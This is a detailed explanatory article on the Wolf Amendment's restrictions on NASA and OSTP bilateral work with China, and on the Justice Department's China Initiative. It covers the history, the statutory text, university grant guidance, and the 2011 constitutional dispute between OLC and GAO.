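# The Wolf Amendment, the China Initiative and the legal risks of US–China scientific contact

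## What are the Wolf Amendment and the China Initiative?

The Wolf Amendment and the China Initiative are two attempts by the United States government to stop American technology from reaching the Chinese state through scientific contact. The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has renewed in yearly spending laws since April 2011, forbids two agencies to fund bilateral work with China without special clearance: NASA and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which is part of the White House. The China Initiative was a criminal enforcement campaign that the Department of Justice ran from November 2018 to February 2022 against economic espionage and against university researchers who had not declared Chinese posts and grants.

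The Wolf Amendment is a spending condition that binds NASA, OSTP and whoever takes their money, so a scientist with no funding from either agency can mostly ignore it. Under the China Initiative, prosecutors used statutes on theft, fraud and false statements that already applied to everyone, and the initiative added no new rules. It changed where investigators looked, so an old omission on a form could become more dangerous.

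### How a spending condition works

Congress funds most agencies one year at a time, through appropriations acts. These acts also set conditions on how the money is used, called appropriations riders. Streeter (2007), in *Appropriations Bills*, a guide for the Congressional Research Service (Congress's own research arm), explains that because an act covers one fiscal year, lawyers presume that its riders do too, unless the text clearly makes them permanent with a word such as "hereafter". Supporters of a rider therefore have to get it into every year's act, and opponents can end it without a repeal if Congress leaves it out once. The next funding deadline is 11 December 2026.

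House and Senate rules discourage members from making policy in spending bills. But Congress may authorise an activity and still decline to fund it, so members can phrase a policy as a refusal of money. Saturno (2023), in *Limitations in Appropriations Measures*, gives an example from a fortifications bill for fiscal year 1910. The chair rejected an amendment requiring the army to buy American-made materials, then accepted it once its sponsor had reworded it as a ban on spending money on any others. Wolf's clause takes the same form, beginning "None of the funds". An official who spends against such a condition breaks the Antideficiency Act, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, forbids spending that violates any limit Congress has placed on an agency's budget.

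### Grants, talent programmes and the chilling effect

Federal research money usually goes to a university rather than to the scientist who applied for it. The scientist writes a proposal and the university submits it. If the agency approves it, the university receives and manages the grant and is responsible for meeting its terms. With the proposal, each senior researcher lists other jobs and other sources of research funding. Agencies first asked for this list to avoid paying twice for the same work and to check that the applicant had time to do it. Later they also used it to check for foreign obligations.

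NASA's grant terms include a promise about China, which links the spending ban to the disclosure form. *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes a civil settlement that the University of Delaware reached in December 2024 over a 2020 NASA grant. The government alleged that the university had caused NASA to violate the Wolf Amendment by failing to disclose that a professor on the project had a job at a Chinese university, belonged to a Chinese talent programme and received money from China's main science foundation.

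Applicants had some reason to be confused about what to list. At a 2021 meeting covered in the American Institute of Physics' policy news, Representative Jamie Raskin called the federal requirements an "inconsistent jumble". Agencies were still trying to align their separate rules at the time.

A talent programme is a Chinese state scheme that pays scientists abroad to work in or with China. The best known is the Thousand Talents Plan, which Beijing began in 2008. Recruits might move to China or spend a few months a year there, in return for salary, laboratory funds and a title. The Select Committee regards such schemes as a way to recruit people with access to foreign technology. For most academics, joining one was lawful during the China Initiative. Professors commonly hold visiting posts elsewhere with their employer's consent, and no general statute treated posts in China differently.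 The legal risk came from hiding the post from a university or a grant agency. The US government restricted membership itself piecemeal. The Department of Energy barred its own staff and laboratory contractors from taking part in 2019, and in August 2022 Congress told research agencies to exclude members of programmes it classed as "malign" from their grants.

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear investigation or punishment. For example, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2021 over his Chinese ties and dropped the case a year later. He could still seek federal grants but stopped applying. "I have decided that's not worth the risk," he told The Daily Northwestern (2025). If a researcher starts declaring a Chinese salary for fear of prosecution, that is ordinary deterrence rather than a chilling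 effect. The same fear can produce both, which makes the chilling effect hard to measure.

### From the Cox report to Wolf's clause

The suspicion behind the Wolf Amendment goes back to the 1990s, when American companies were launching satellites on Chinese rockets. Sanctions imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 had banned such launches, but Presidents Bush and Clinton granted waivers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban*. Launches failed in 1992, 1995 and 1996, and two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, helped Chinese engineers work out why. After the *New York Times* disclosed in April 1998 that the Justice Department was investigating whether this help had broken export law, the House set up a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox.

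The declassified version of the House Select Committee's *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), or Cox report, came out on 25 May 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* summarises its 871 pages. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats approved the findings unanimously. They concluded that China had stolen design information on seven American nuclear warheads, and that Hughes and Loral had made Chinese rockets more reliable by passing on know-how without the required licences. The report also said that, besides spying, China gathered intelligence by reading unclassified publications and talking with American scientists at the national laboratories, which meant that, on the committee's view, even an ordinary scientific conversation could be a security risk.

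John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, called it "a reach" to say that stolen secrets had given China warhead designs equal to America's. He also noted that the report credited Chinese rockets with a possible gain in reliability but none in range, payload or accuracy. The satellite affair still led Congress to move satellite licensing back to the State Department. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002 and Hughes and Boeing for $32 million in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the episode.

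The link between the Cox report and the Wolf Amendment is indirect. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, did not mention the report when he explained his clause to a congressional commission in May 2011. His ally Dana Rohrabacher drew the connection that November. In his opening remarks at a hearing on contacts with China, Rohrabacher asked how NASA and OSTP would avoid a repeat of Hughes and Loral. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs printed the hearing as *Efforts to Transfer America's Leading Edge Science to China* (2011).

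Wolf's immediate grievance was about officials' travel to China. He told the same hearing that in autumn 2010 he had learned from the press that NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, was about to spend a week there discussing space cooperation. He then found that John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser and the head of OSTP, had spent 21 days there on three trips in a single year. Wolf chaired the House subcommittee that wrote both agencies' budgets. In *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025), Dan Hart and Dean Cheng disagree about how much of what followed was pique. Hart, a space executive who favours repeal, blames a personal quarrel and cites Bolden's recollection that Wolf had promised to "make us pay". Cheng, an analyst who would keep the clause, stresses that Bolden refused to brief Congress on his visits, which is compatible with Hart's account.

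Wolf gave two kinds of reason, one about technology and the other about human rights. In *Wolf Statement at U.S.-China Commission Hearing* (2011), he argued that China's army ran its space programme, so cooperating in space would help that army, and that Chinese hackers had already attacked American agencies and the computers in his own office. On human rights, he cited Catholic bishops in jail or in hiding, 689 Tibetan prisoners of conscience, and Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner then in a Chinese prison. In his view, a government that behaved this way did not deserve to be rewarded with cooperation. The two reasons call for different tests of success, because a security measure works if it stops technology from leaking, while a rebuke works, if at all, by changing Beijing's conduct.

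Wolf put the clause into the law that funded the government for the rest of fiscal year 2011, as section 1340. The text, which Federal Times printed in *NASA's budget prohibits work with, visitors from China*, made an exception only for activities authorised by a new law. Later versions added certification, the formal statement to Congress that now lets some work go ahead. Wolf's foreword to the Select Committee's 2026 report describes an FBI check as part of the original standard, but section 1340 contains no such check.

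### From two failed cases to the China Initiative

Federal prosecutors were charging scientists of Chinese origin before the China Initiative began. The initiative's critics often cite two of these earlier cases, which prosecutors dropped in 2015.

Sherry Chen forecast floods as a hydrologist at the National Weather Service. In October 2014 the government accused her of taking information about American dams from a restricted database for a contact in China, and of lying to investigators. According to the ACLU's *Wrongly Prosecuted Chinese American Scientist Moves Forward With New Complaint*, written from her side of the case, the accusation rested on her using a password that her whole office shared to access a database relevant to her work. She faced up to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2015, but the Commerce Department, which runs the Weather Service, fired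 her anyway. A federal administrative judge later found the dismissal unlawful. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *U.S. Government to Pay $1.8 Million in Damages* (2022) reports that she won $550,000 and an annuity worth $1.25 million in November 2022.

In May 2015 prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, with four counts of wire fraud, for which he faced up to 80 years in prison. They alleged that he had shared with China the design of a "pocket heater", a device for making thin superconducting films, after signing an agreement to keep it confidential. Conover (2015), writing for the American Physical Society, described how the case failed. Expert witnesses, including a co-inventor of the pocket heater, swore that the devices in Xi's emails were different heaters. Other emails offered help with oxide films, but the pocket heater makes a material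 that forms only without oxygen. The government withdrew the charges that September, saying only that "additional information" had come to its attention. Xi sued in 2017, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that an appeals court had revived claims dismissed by a lower court.

Twenty-two members of Congress asked whether race had played a part in Chen's indictment, and the Justice Department denied that it had. In both cases, the claim that secrets had passed to China did not survive scrutiny. Prosecutors can charge a researcher with leaving a Chinese post off a grant application without making any such claim. Ambrose (2022) observed in *Discarding 'China Initiative' Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security* that few of the Initiative's cases against academics alleged theft or spying, and most concerned non-disclosure.

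Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, a week before he left office. In the launch speech, *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage* (2018), he announced an indictment in an industrial case, the alleged theft of trade secrets worth up to $8.75 billion from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. He put the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division in charge, with a group that included five US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts.

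The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Session's China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) lists ten goals, starting with trade secret theft. Most of the others concern matters outside the laboratory, such as foreign investment, telecommunications supply chains, unregistered foreign agents and bribery by Chinese companies. Two deal with campuses: a plan to educate colleges about Chinese influence, and a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers and others "coopted into transferring technology contrary to U.S. interests". None mentions grant applications. Yet Andrew Lelling, one of the five US attorneys, said in December 2021 that the point had been to deter academics from failing to disclose Chinese affiliations, so either the aim had changed since 2018 or the fact sheet had omitted it. In remarks quoted in Asia News Network's *'We might be seen as spies'*,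 he added that "the point's been made" because every academic scientist was now worried.

### Timeline to 2026

- **May 1999:** The Cox committee publishes its declassified report.
- **April 2011:** Congress passes Wolf's clause.
- **March and September 2015:** Prosecutors drop the charges against Sherry Chen, then those against Xiaoxing Xi.
- **November 2018:** Sessions launches the China Initiative.
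- **February 2022:** The Justice Department ends it under that name.
- **December 2024:** The University of Delaware settles over its NASA grant.
- **February 2026:** Two committee chairmen, John Moolenaar in the House and Chuck Grassley in the Senate, ask NASA to account for possible breaches of the Wolf Amendment.
- **May 2026:** Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and China announces a government dialogue on AI.

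Both measures matter to people who arrange AI safety exchanges, meaning contact between Americans and Chinese about preventing harm from AI. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, as a possible participant in the new official dialogue, and the Wolf Amendment covers OSTP. Private foundations pay for much of the unofficial contact, including the twelve rounds of talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes. The ban on NASA and OSTP spending does not apply to that money, but an American participant with a federal grant still fills in disclosure forms of the kind that prosecutors used as evidence under the China Initiative. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*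 (2025) raises the possibility that more robust and controllable AI would make China a stronger competitor, much as the Cox committee feared that help with failed satellite launches would give China better missiles. It also gives the counterargument that China's researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques on their own.

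## What does the Wolf Amendment forbid and allow?

The Wolf Amendment is four short paragraphs in the act that funds NASA. The current version is section 526 of *Public Law 119–74* (2026), which became law on 23 January. Paragraph (a) bars spending on bilateral work with China, and paragraph (b) bars spending on visits by Chinese officials to NASA sites. Paragraphs (c) and (d) set out the certification that can lift either ban. None of the four defines "bilateral" or "China", so a scientist who wants to know whether a joint paper is lawful has to consult NASA's guidance and the university rules based on it.

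### The text, part by part

Paragraph (a) applies to NASA and OSTP. It does not restrict the National Science Foundation, which is funded by the same act. The clause restricts spending rather than people, but this makes little difference to NASA and OSTP officials, because their salaries come from the restricted funds and they therefore spend those funds at every working meeting. (Government lawyers have disputed whether Congress may restrict OSTP in this way.) A professor with a NASA grant often has other funds, which the clause does not restrict.

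The ban covers planning as well as joint work itself. The agencies may not use the money even to design or plan a bilateral "policy, program, order, or contract of any kind", let alone to carry one out. An official who spends a paid afternoon planning a shared mission with Chinese engineers has arguably broken the rule, even if nothing comes of the plan. Some arrangements clearly fall under the ban. When the first version became law in 2011, NASA suspended its only active agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on geodynamics (the study of the forces that move and deform the Earth). Its joint working groups with China's space agency also stopped, Federal Times reported.

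Harder cases depend on the meaning of the phrase "bilaterally in any way". "In any way" suggests that Congress meant to cover informal cooperation as well as signed agreements. The Select Committee reads it that way in *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, applying the ban to joint research, data sharing, personnel exchanges, training and conferences. Grammatically, though, the phrase describes the purpose of a policy, programme, order or contract. On a narrower reading, the clause covers only those four things and excludes any other cooperation, however close.

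NASA takes the narrower reading when it comes to conversation. *PRC FAQ for ROSES* is the agency's guidance for scientists who answer one of its regular calls for research proposals. In it, NASA reasons that a general scientific discussion is not a policy, programme, order or contract, so its staff may have one with Chinese researchers. They may not discuss bilateral collaboration between NASA and a Chinese body, presumably because that would count as planning it. There is less dispute over the word "bilaterally", since even the Select Committee accepts that the clause does not prohibit multilateral work.

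Congress can exempt a particular activity by passing a law that specifically authorises it, but that law has to be newer than the spending act. Congress re-enacts the clause every year, so an authorisation passed in 2025 would not satisfy the version of January 2026.

Paragraph (b) forbids spending on "the hosting of official Chinese visitors" at sites that NASA owns or uses. The word "bilateral" does not appear there, so the ban applies even if guests from other countries are also invited, but it does not apply to events held elsewhere. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) for NASA. Its guidance, *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*, allows researchers to invite a speaker from a Chinese state laboratory to a multilateral conference that NASA partly funds, as long as it takes place away from NASA's facilities and JPL. Paragraph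 (b) does not cover OSTP's offices, where only the general ban on bilateral work applies.

Section 532 of the same act deals with the travel that first angered Wolf. It requires NASA, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation to report to the appropriations committees every quarter on any official trip to China by an employee, and on its purpose. OSTP is not covered, although Wolf had also complained about its director's trips.

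The clause will probably survive the next budget unchanged. The House spending bill for fiscal year 2027, which the Appropriations Committee approved in May 2026, repeats all four paragraphs word for word, again as section 526. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Senate subcommittee released its own draft on 12 November, when the House had still not passed its bill. A stopgap law keeps NASA at its 2026 funding level until 11 December, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) cites this law as Public Law 119–103. Stopgap laws normally carry over the previous year's funding conditions, so section 526 still applies.

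The *Frank Wolf Space Security Act*, a House bill of July 2025, would end the yearly renewals by turning the clause into a permanent ban on the use of any federal funds. It would also extend the ban to a third body, the National Space Council, which coordinates space policy for the White House.

### How certification works

NASA or OSTP can clear an activity that the clause would otherwise bar, including a visit to a NASA site. Paragraphs (c) and (d) require four steps:

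1. The agency consults the FBI about the planned activity.
2. The agency certifies that the activity poses "no risk" of passing technology, data or other information to China, or to a Chinese-owned company, if that information matters to national or economic security.
3. The agency certifies that nobody taking part will knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.
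4. At least 30 days before the activity, the agency sends the certification to the FBI and to the appropriations committees of both houses, with a description of the purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time.

The papers for a meeting on 1 March 2027 would have to reach Congress by 30 January. The text has no exception for emergencies.

The required findings match Wolf's two reasons for the ban, but they differ in strictness. "No risk" is an extreme standard because it gives no weight to an activity's benefits, which officials usually weigh against the risks. It also covers information with economic implications, which could describe much of ordinary engineering. If NASA applied the standard literally, hardly any useful technical meeting could pass. NASA has still certified some activities (fewer than 50, by the Select Committee's count), so its officials have presumably not read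 it that way. The human rights test is much looser. It covers only "knowing" contact with officials about whom the US government has already made a finding. An American delegation could meet an official with a terrible record if the government had never formally ruled on it.

Under section 526, the agency itself certifies an activity. Its only duties to the FBI are to consult it beforehand and send it a copy of the certification afterwards. The text gives the FBI no veto. Accounts often overstate the FBI's role, and both the Select Committee and Wolf himself describe it as the certifying body. Congress does not vote on a certification, although an agency head may hesitate to ignore an objection from the committees that write the agency's budget.

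### How the ban reaches a professor

Section 526 does not mention grants or universities, but NASA applies the restriction to them through its grant terms. According to Case Western Reserve University's *NASA Restrictions on Bilateral Activities with China*, NASA's grant manual includes the restriction, and the official who submits a university's proposal thereby attests, without a separate signature, that the university will comply. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which reprinted the assurance in its analysis of the Select Committee's report, traces it to the 2014 edition of the manual.

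The university promises that it is neither China nor a Chinese-owned company and that it will not collaborate bilaterally with either. The only exception is where NASA has told the university that the agency "has sought a waiver". That must mean certification, although section 526 does not use the word "waiver" and has NASA issue the certification itself. A professor who wants an exception therefore has to persuade NASA to start the process.

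The assurance also covers subrecipients, meaning other institutions that receive part of the grant. If a university in Ohio passes some of its NASA grant to a partner in Texas, and the Texas team does its share of the work with a laboratory in Shanghai, the Ohio university has broken its assurance, even if it didn't know the laboratory was involved.

It also covers cooperation on what NASA calls a "no-exchange-of-funds basis", in which each side pays its own costs and no money crosses a border. Scientists in different countries often collaborate this way. NASA warns grant holders that they may not spend its money on any part of a bilateral project, including the American part.

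Read literally, the assurance is wider than the statute, because the university promises that "the proposer" will not collaborate bilaterally with China, and the proposer is the whole university. Many American research universities have some joint project with a Chinese one, so on that reading few of them could honestly apply to NASA. NASA reads the assurance more narrowly. In its FAQ, the agency tells scientists that they may hold a National Science Foundation grant for work in China alongside a NASA grant, if they spend no NASA money on the Chinese project and keep researchers from Chinese institutions out of the NASA one. Ropes & Gray complain that the Select Committee never discussed this common situation, in which NASA pays for, say, half of a researcher's time and other funds support an unrelated Chinese collaboration. The FAQ covers this situation, but it protects universities less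 than wording in the assurance itself would, because the government can sue over the assurance.

If NASA finds a breach, it can refuse to cover the costs, end the grant, or refer the university for suspension or debarment, which would bar it from federal awards. Prosecutors and government lawyers have also based fraud cases on the assurance. When a researcher's Chinese partner leaves an existing project, NASA will keep funding the project if the contracting officer is told that the affiliation has ended and will not resume.

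### Does a university count as "China"?

The assurance affects academics mainly because NASA has decided that it covers Chinese universities as well as the Chinese government and Chinese companies. NASA's guidebook for grant applicants, as quoted by Stony Brook University, defines "China or Chinese-owned Company" as the Chinese state, any company the state owns, and any company incorporated under Chinese law. NASA considers Chinese universities "and other similar institutions" to be incorporated under Chinese law, so the definition includes them.

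Ropes & Gray objects that the language of the Wolf Amendment does not directly support this, and the firm is right about the wording, since a university is not a company in ordinary English. NASA also defines Chinese ownership by place of incorporation, which has odd results. An American manufacturer's subsidiary incorporated in Shanghai would count as Chinese-owned, while a Delaware company owned by a private Chinese investor apparently would not.

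NASA could have reached almost the same result with a shorter argument. Most Chinese universities are public bodies, so working with one arguably means working with part of the Chinese state, and the statute explicitly covers "China". NASA's FAQ comes close to this argument when it restricts people affiliated with "an institution of the Chinese state". The argument is weaker for private universities and for the joint-venture campuses that foreign universities run with Chinese partners. The Select Committee lists papers written with such campuses among the ambiguous cases.

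Ropes & Gray first found the definition in the February 2021 edition of the guidebook, and the 2020 edition does not contain it. But NASA's grant circular of 26 September 2012 already included the sentence about universities. The University of California's *Restrictions on Funding Activities with the People's Republic of China (PRC)* (2020), a one-page summary of that circular for staff, states that the ban covers Chinese universities, subrecipients and unpaid work. The 2021 guidebook therefore put an existing reading where applicants were more likely to see it. The dates matter when the government accuses someone of making a false assurance, because a university's grants office could have known NASA's position from 2012, while a scientist who read only the guidebook might not have seen it until 2021.

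### Two countries or three

Whether work is bilateral or multilateral depends on how many countries' institutions take part. If an astronomer at Caltech writes a paper with only a colleague at Peking University, the paper is bilateral, and NASA forbids the astronomer to spend its grant money on journal fees or other expenses for it. Adding co-authors from Stanford and Chicago changes nothing because, as Caltech points out, several American institutions working with a Chinese one still involve only two countries. Adding one co-author from a Canadian university normally makes the paper multilateral, so NASA's money can pay for it.

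The rule is easy to apply, but it has little to do with the risk of leaks, because the colleague in Beijing learns as much from the paper with a Canadian author as from the one without. Counting countries makes more sense for Wolf's other aim, which was to deny the Chinese government the status of a partner. Authors could also evade the rule by adding a Canadian who has done almost nothing. The Select Committee has flagged papers that it considers multilateral in name only. NASA could take the same view, because its FAQ says only that papers with authors from other countries are "generally" multilateral.

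In their acknowledgements, scientists often thank every agency that has supported them, whether or not its money paid for the work. In the Select Committee's view, a paper that credits NASA and has co-authors at Chinese institutions creates a "strong presumption" that the research was part of the NASA award. An astronomer who paid for such a paper from another grant, but thanked NASA out of habit, would have to explain that the NASA award did not cover the work.

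Suppose the astronomer wants to attend a conference in China. NASA lets its employees and grant holders attend some large multilateral conferences, and gives the International Astronomical Union's 2012 general assembly in Beijing as an example. Caltech allows NASA money to pay for the trip. But the traveller may not discuss bilateral collaboration with Chinese participants during the trip, and JPL employees may not visit a Chinese university or give a talk at one.

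Under NASA's guidance, two scientists may talk privately about their field over coffee at the Beijing conference, as long as they do not start planning a joint project. Caltech's rule is stricter. It treats any meeting between its employees and Chinese visitors as bilateral, and therefore forbidden, unless someone from an institution in a third country takes part. The rule concerns visitors to NASA-backed conferences, but its logic would also cover the coffee in Beijing. Caltech does not explain why its rule is stricter. One plausible reason is that a university can check who was in a room more easily than what they talked about.

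The restrictions are loosest for public data. NASA does not regard posting material on a public website as bilateral activity, and Chinese institutions can still access its published data. The astronomer may likewise use Chinese data that is public or comes through the archive of an international group to which China belongs, but may not make an agreement, even an oral one, with a Chinese organisation to get it. Case Western Reserve also forbids its researchers to send NASA-funded data directly to Chinese institutions.

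NASA and the universities have settled a number of smaller cases in the same spirit:

| Activity by someone with NASA funding | Answer | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper by authors in China | Allowed, unless NASA pays for the reviewing and the journal is based in China | NASA |
| Lending materials to a scientist in China | Forbidden | Caltech |
| Buying off-the-shelf goods from a Chinese company | Allowed | Caltech, UC Riverside |
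| Paying a Chinese company for research or development | Forbidden | Caltech |
| Writing to a Chinese agency for an international working group | Allowed, on the group's letterhead where possible | Caltech |
| Bilateral work with a partner in Hong Kong or Macau | Forbidden, as for the rest of China | NASA |
| Bilateral work with a partner in Taiwan | Allowed | NASA |

### Affiliation, not nationality

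NASA applies the restriction based on where people work, not their citizenship. According to its FAQ, a Chinese citizen with a post at an American university may join a NASA project. An American citizen with a post at a Chinese university may join only if the work is multilateral. Caltech explains that affiliation with a Chinese state institution brings the restriction with it "even if the person is an American citizen".

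A Chinese postdoctoral researcher in California is eligible for NASA funding, but may still face a check that an Italian colleague does not. According to UC Riverside, NASA's grants guidance has agency officers review the participation of Chinese nationals before making an award. The university says its own policy forbids it to accept restrictions based on citizenship, and that it watches for them.

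The amendment is hardest to apply to people with posts in both countries. In Caltech's examples, a senior researcher with one Chinese and one non-Chinese university post may join a NASA project under the non-Chinese one, but a visiting postdoctoral researcher at an American university may not do any NASA-funded work if that person also has a job at a Chinese university. Caltech does not explain why it treats the two differently. It avoids the problem for its own employees by forbidding any affiliation with a Chinese institution, including a seat on an advisory board. The University of Delaware's settlement over a professor's undeclared Chinese job suggests that this caution is sensible.

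The gap between research and publication adds another complication. Ropes & Gray describe a postdoctoral researcher who does all the work for a paper in the United States, then takes a professorship in China before the journal publishes it. The paper may list both employers under the author's name. The Select Committee looked for violations by searching published papers, and such a search would show an American–Chinese collaboration even though nobody on the project worked for a Chinese institution while NASA was funding it.

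Some universities apply the restriction more broadly. Northwestern University advises NASA-funded researchers that people with connections to Chinese institutions may not take part in their projects, whatever their nationality, according to *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). "Connections" could cover much more than a current job, perhaps even an honorary title or a continuing friendship with a former supervisor. NASA told Rock-Torcivia that it had not adopted a new interpretation of the clause or issued new guidance on it.

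## Can Congress bar the White House from science talks with China?

Universities accept NASA's terms because they want its grants, but the White House resisted section 1340. Three weeks after it became law in April 2011, OSTP's director, John Holdren, met China's science minister, Wan Gang, in Washington. By October, the president's lawyers had told OSTP that it could hold such meetings, while Congress's lawyers had found that OSTP broke the law by holding them.

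### The meetings of May 2011

OSTP had coordinated the American side of scientific cooperation with China since 1979, when the two governments signed an agreement that gave it the job. Holdren had extended that agreement in January 2011, three months before Congress passed the ban. A commission under the agreement managed joint work on subjects such as farming, energy, health and nuclear safety. In 2010 the commission had also started a Dialogue on Innovation Policy, where officials argued about patents and market access.

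The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress and gives it legal opinions on how agencies use their money. *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Armstrong, 2011), a GAO lawyer's testimony to the House, describes the May meetings. Holdren opened and closed the innovation dialogue on 6 May. OSTP told GAO that one aim of the dialogue was to persuade China to drop procurement and intellectual property rules that discriminated against foreign firms. On 8 May OSTP gave a dinner for Chinese dignitaries. On 9 and 10 May Holdren spoke at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a much broader meeting that the secretaries of state and the treasury led for the United States. OSTP put its costs at about $3,500 for the dinner and nine employees' time.

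The day after the talks ended, Wolf wrote to GAO to ask whether OSTP had violated his clause. Five days later, Holdren wrote to the Speaker of the House that Congress could not use its control of spending to interfere with the president's diplomacy.

OSTP could have made a less ambitious defence by reading the clause as narrowly as NASA now does for scientific conversation, and arguing that complaining about Chinese patent rules was not a policy, programme, order or contract. That argument would have been shaky, because a regular dialogue under a standing agreement looks a lot like a programme. OSTP instead argued that Congress could not apply the clause to its meetings, and did not dispute that the clause covered them.

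### The case for the president

OSTP's lawyers took the question to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which gives the executive branch its most authoritative legal advice. OLC's formal opinion, *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011), concludes that section 1340 was unconstitutional when applied to "most, if not all" of the activities OSTP had asked about. Virginia Seitz, who headed OLC, signed the opinion on 19 September 2011, although OLC had given OSTP the same advice earlier.

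Seitz began with the president's constitutional powers to make treaties and to appoint and receive ambassadors. She concluded from these powers and from long practice that the president alone decides when the United States negotiates, what about, and who speaks for it. She argued that science talks are diplomacy like any other, and pointed out that several diplomats at the American embassy in Beijing worked mainly on scientific cooperation. The president could therefore send Holdren, and might have good reason to, since sending a well-known scientist with a White House title shows the other side that the subject matters.

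This left the objection that Congress had not forbidden anything and had only declined to pay. Seitz answered that Congress may refuse money or attach conditions to it, but may not use a condition to control something it could not control directly. She cited Supreme Court Justice Byron White, who had rejected the idea that Congress could weaken the president's pardon power by refusing to buy the pen and paper.

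The protection she described covers the staff work before a meeting, travel, interpreters, room hire, meals and small gifts. It also covers OSTP employees who support a working group of business and university experts, as long as the group's advice contributes to the official talks.

Seitz's opinion does not exempt everything OSTP might do with China. Congress may stop an agency from carrying out an agreement that diplomats have negotiated. In Seitz's example, OSTP and China agree on energy-efficiency targets, and American companies then hold a conference on how to meet them. Congress could bar OSTP from spending money on that conference, but not from checking how well the agreement was working in preparation for the next round of talks. Because Seitz left the clause in force wherever it did not affect diplomacy, her opinion is little help to a NASA engineer who wants to build an instrument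 with Chinese colleagues.

She also concluded that OSTP could stay on the government committee that reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses, this time relying on the clause's wording instead of the Constitution. She read the clause as covering only dealings that are "in some sense cooperative", and she considered imposing conditions on a Chinese buyer to be regulation. OSTP might have used the same reading to defend the parts of the May meetings in which it pressed China to change its rules.

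### The case for Congress

GAO gave Wolf its decision on 11 October. Its general counsel, Lynn Gibson, found the clause's meaning plain and noted that OSTP did not dispute the facts. Holdren and his staff had taken part directly in bilateral talks, and no later law had authorised them to do so.

Gibson found a second violation, of the Antideficiency Act. This law usually applies when an agency spends more than Congress has provided, but it also applies when Congress has barred spending for a particular purpose, because the amount available for that purpose is then zero. On this reasoning, OSTP had overspent by the whole $3,500, even though it had plenty of money left for other things. An agency that breaks the act must report the violation to the president and Congress, and Gibson told OSTP to do so.

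GAO did not say whether section 1340 was constitutional. Armstrong wrote that this question "is properly reserved for the courts", and GAO applies a law as written until a court strikes it down. The two opinions therefore do not strictly contradict each other, since GAO worked out what followed if the clause was valid, and OLC decided that it was not valid for these meetings.

Congress has a constitutional argument, although GAO did not need to make it. The Constitution allows no money to leave the Treasury without an appropriation. If the president may spend money that Congress has withheld whenever the purpose is diplomatic, Congress loses much of its control over a large part of government. Congress created OSTP by statute in 1976 and could abolish it or give it no money, so it seems odd that Congress cannot fund it for domestic work only. Section 1340 also left the president many other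 envoys, including the whole State Department.

Seitz's argument is strongest on the choice of envoy. If Congress could rule out the president's science adviser, it could also rule out the secretary of state, and the president could negotiate only through people Congress allowed. Her argument is weaker as a statement of settled law, because many of the authorities she cites are earlier OLC opinions and past presidents' objections to bills, which are the executive branch's own account of its powers. The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a case about the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem. It struck down a rule made by Congress, but on the narrow ground that only the president can recognise foreign governments and their territory. It declined to endorse a general exclusive presidential power over diplomatic relations, which is close to what OLC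 had claimed.

### Why no court decided

Gibson knew of no court that had reviewed the clause, and it is hard to see who would have brought the case. Federal courts hear only people who can show an injury, and a private citizen suffers none when Holdren has dinner with a Chinese minister. The Justice Department is the obvious body to act against an official who misuses public money. SpaceNews reported that Wolf wrote to ask it to hold Holdren "to full account", but the department had already told OSTP that the meetings were lawful.

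GAO cannot force an agency to accept its view of the law. When reporters asked about GAO's decision, OSTP spokesman Rick Weiss replied that OLC's opinions took precedence, according to NASA Watch's *Hearing*. The executive branch generally takes the same view. Congress disagrees, but it has easier ways to punish a small office than suing over $3,500.

### Congress turns to the budget

In July 2011, before either opinion came out, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut OSTP's budget from $6.6 million to $3 million, Physics Today reported. Wolf's subcommittee justified the cut by saying that OSTP's "disregard" for the ban showed a lack of respect for Congress. The cut was only the House committee's proposal, and the Senate passed its own measure.

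Seitz's opinion does not protect OSTP from a cut of this kind. She ruled out conditions on money that Congress had "otherwise appropriated", but Congress can still appropriate less. The cut would have been crude, however, because it would have reduced OSTP's advice to the president on science at home, which is most of its work, as well as its dealings with China.

Congress also kept the clause. Wolf's subcommittee had already approved extending it into fiscal year 2012 when Nature (2011) reported on the dispute that October. Later versions added certification, which let OSTP hold a meeting without asking Congress for a new law or defying the clause.

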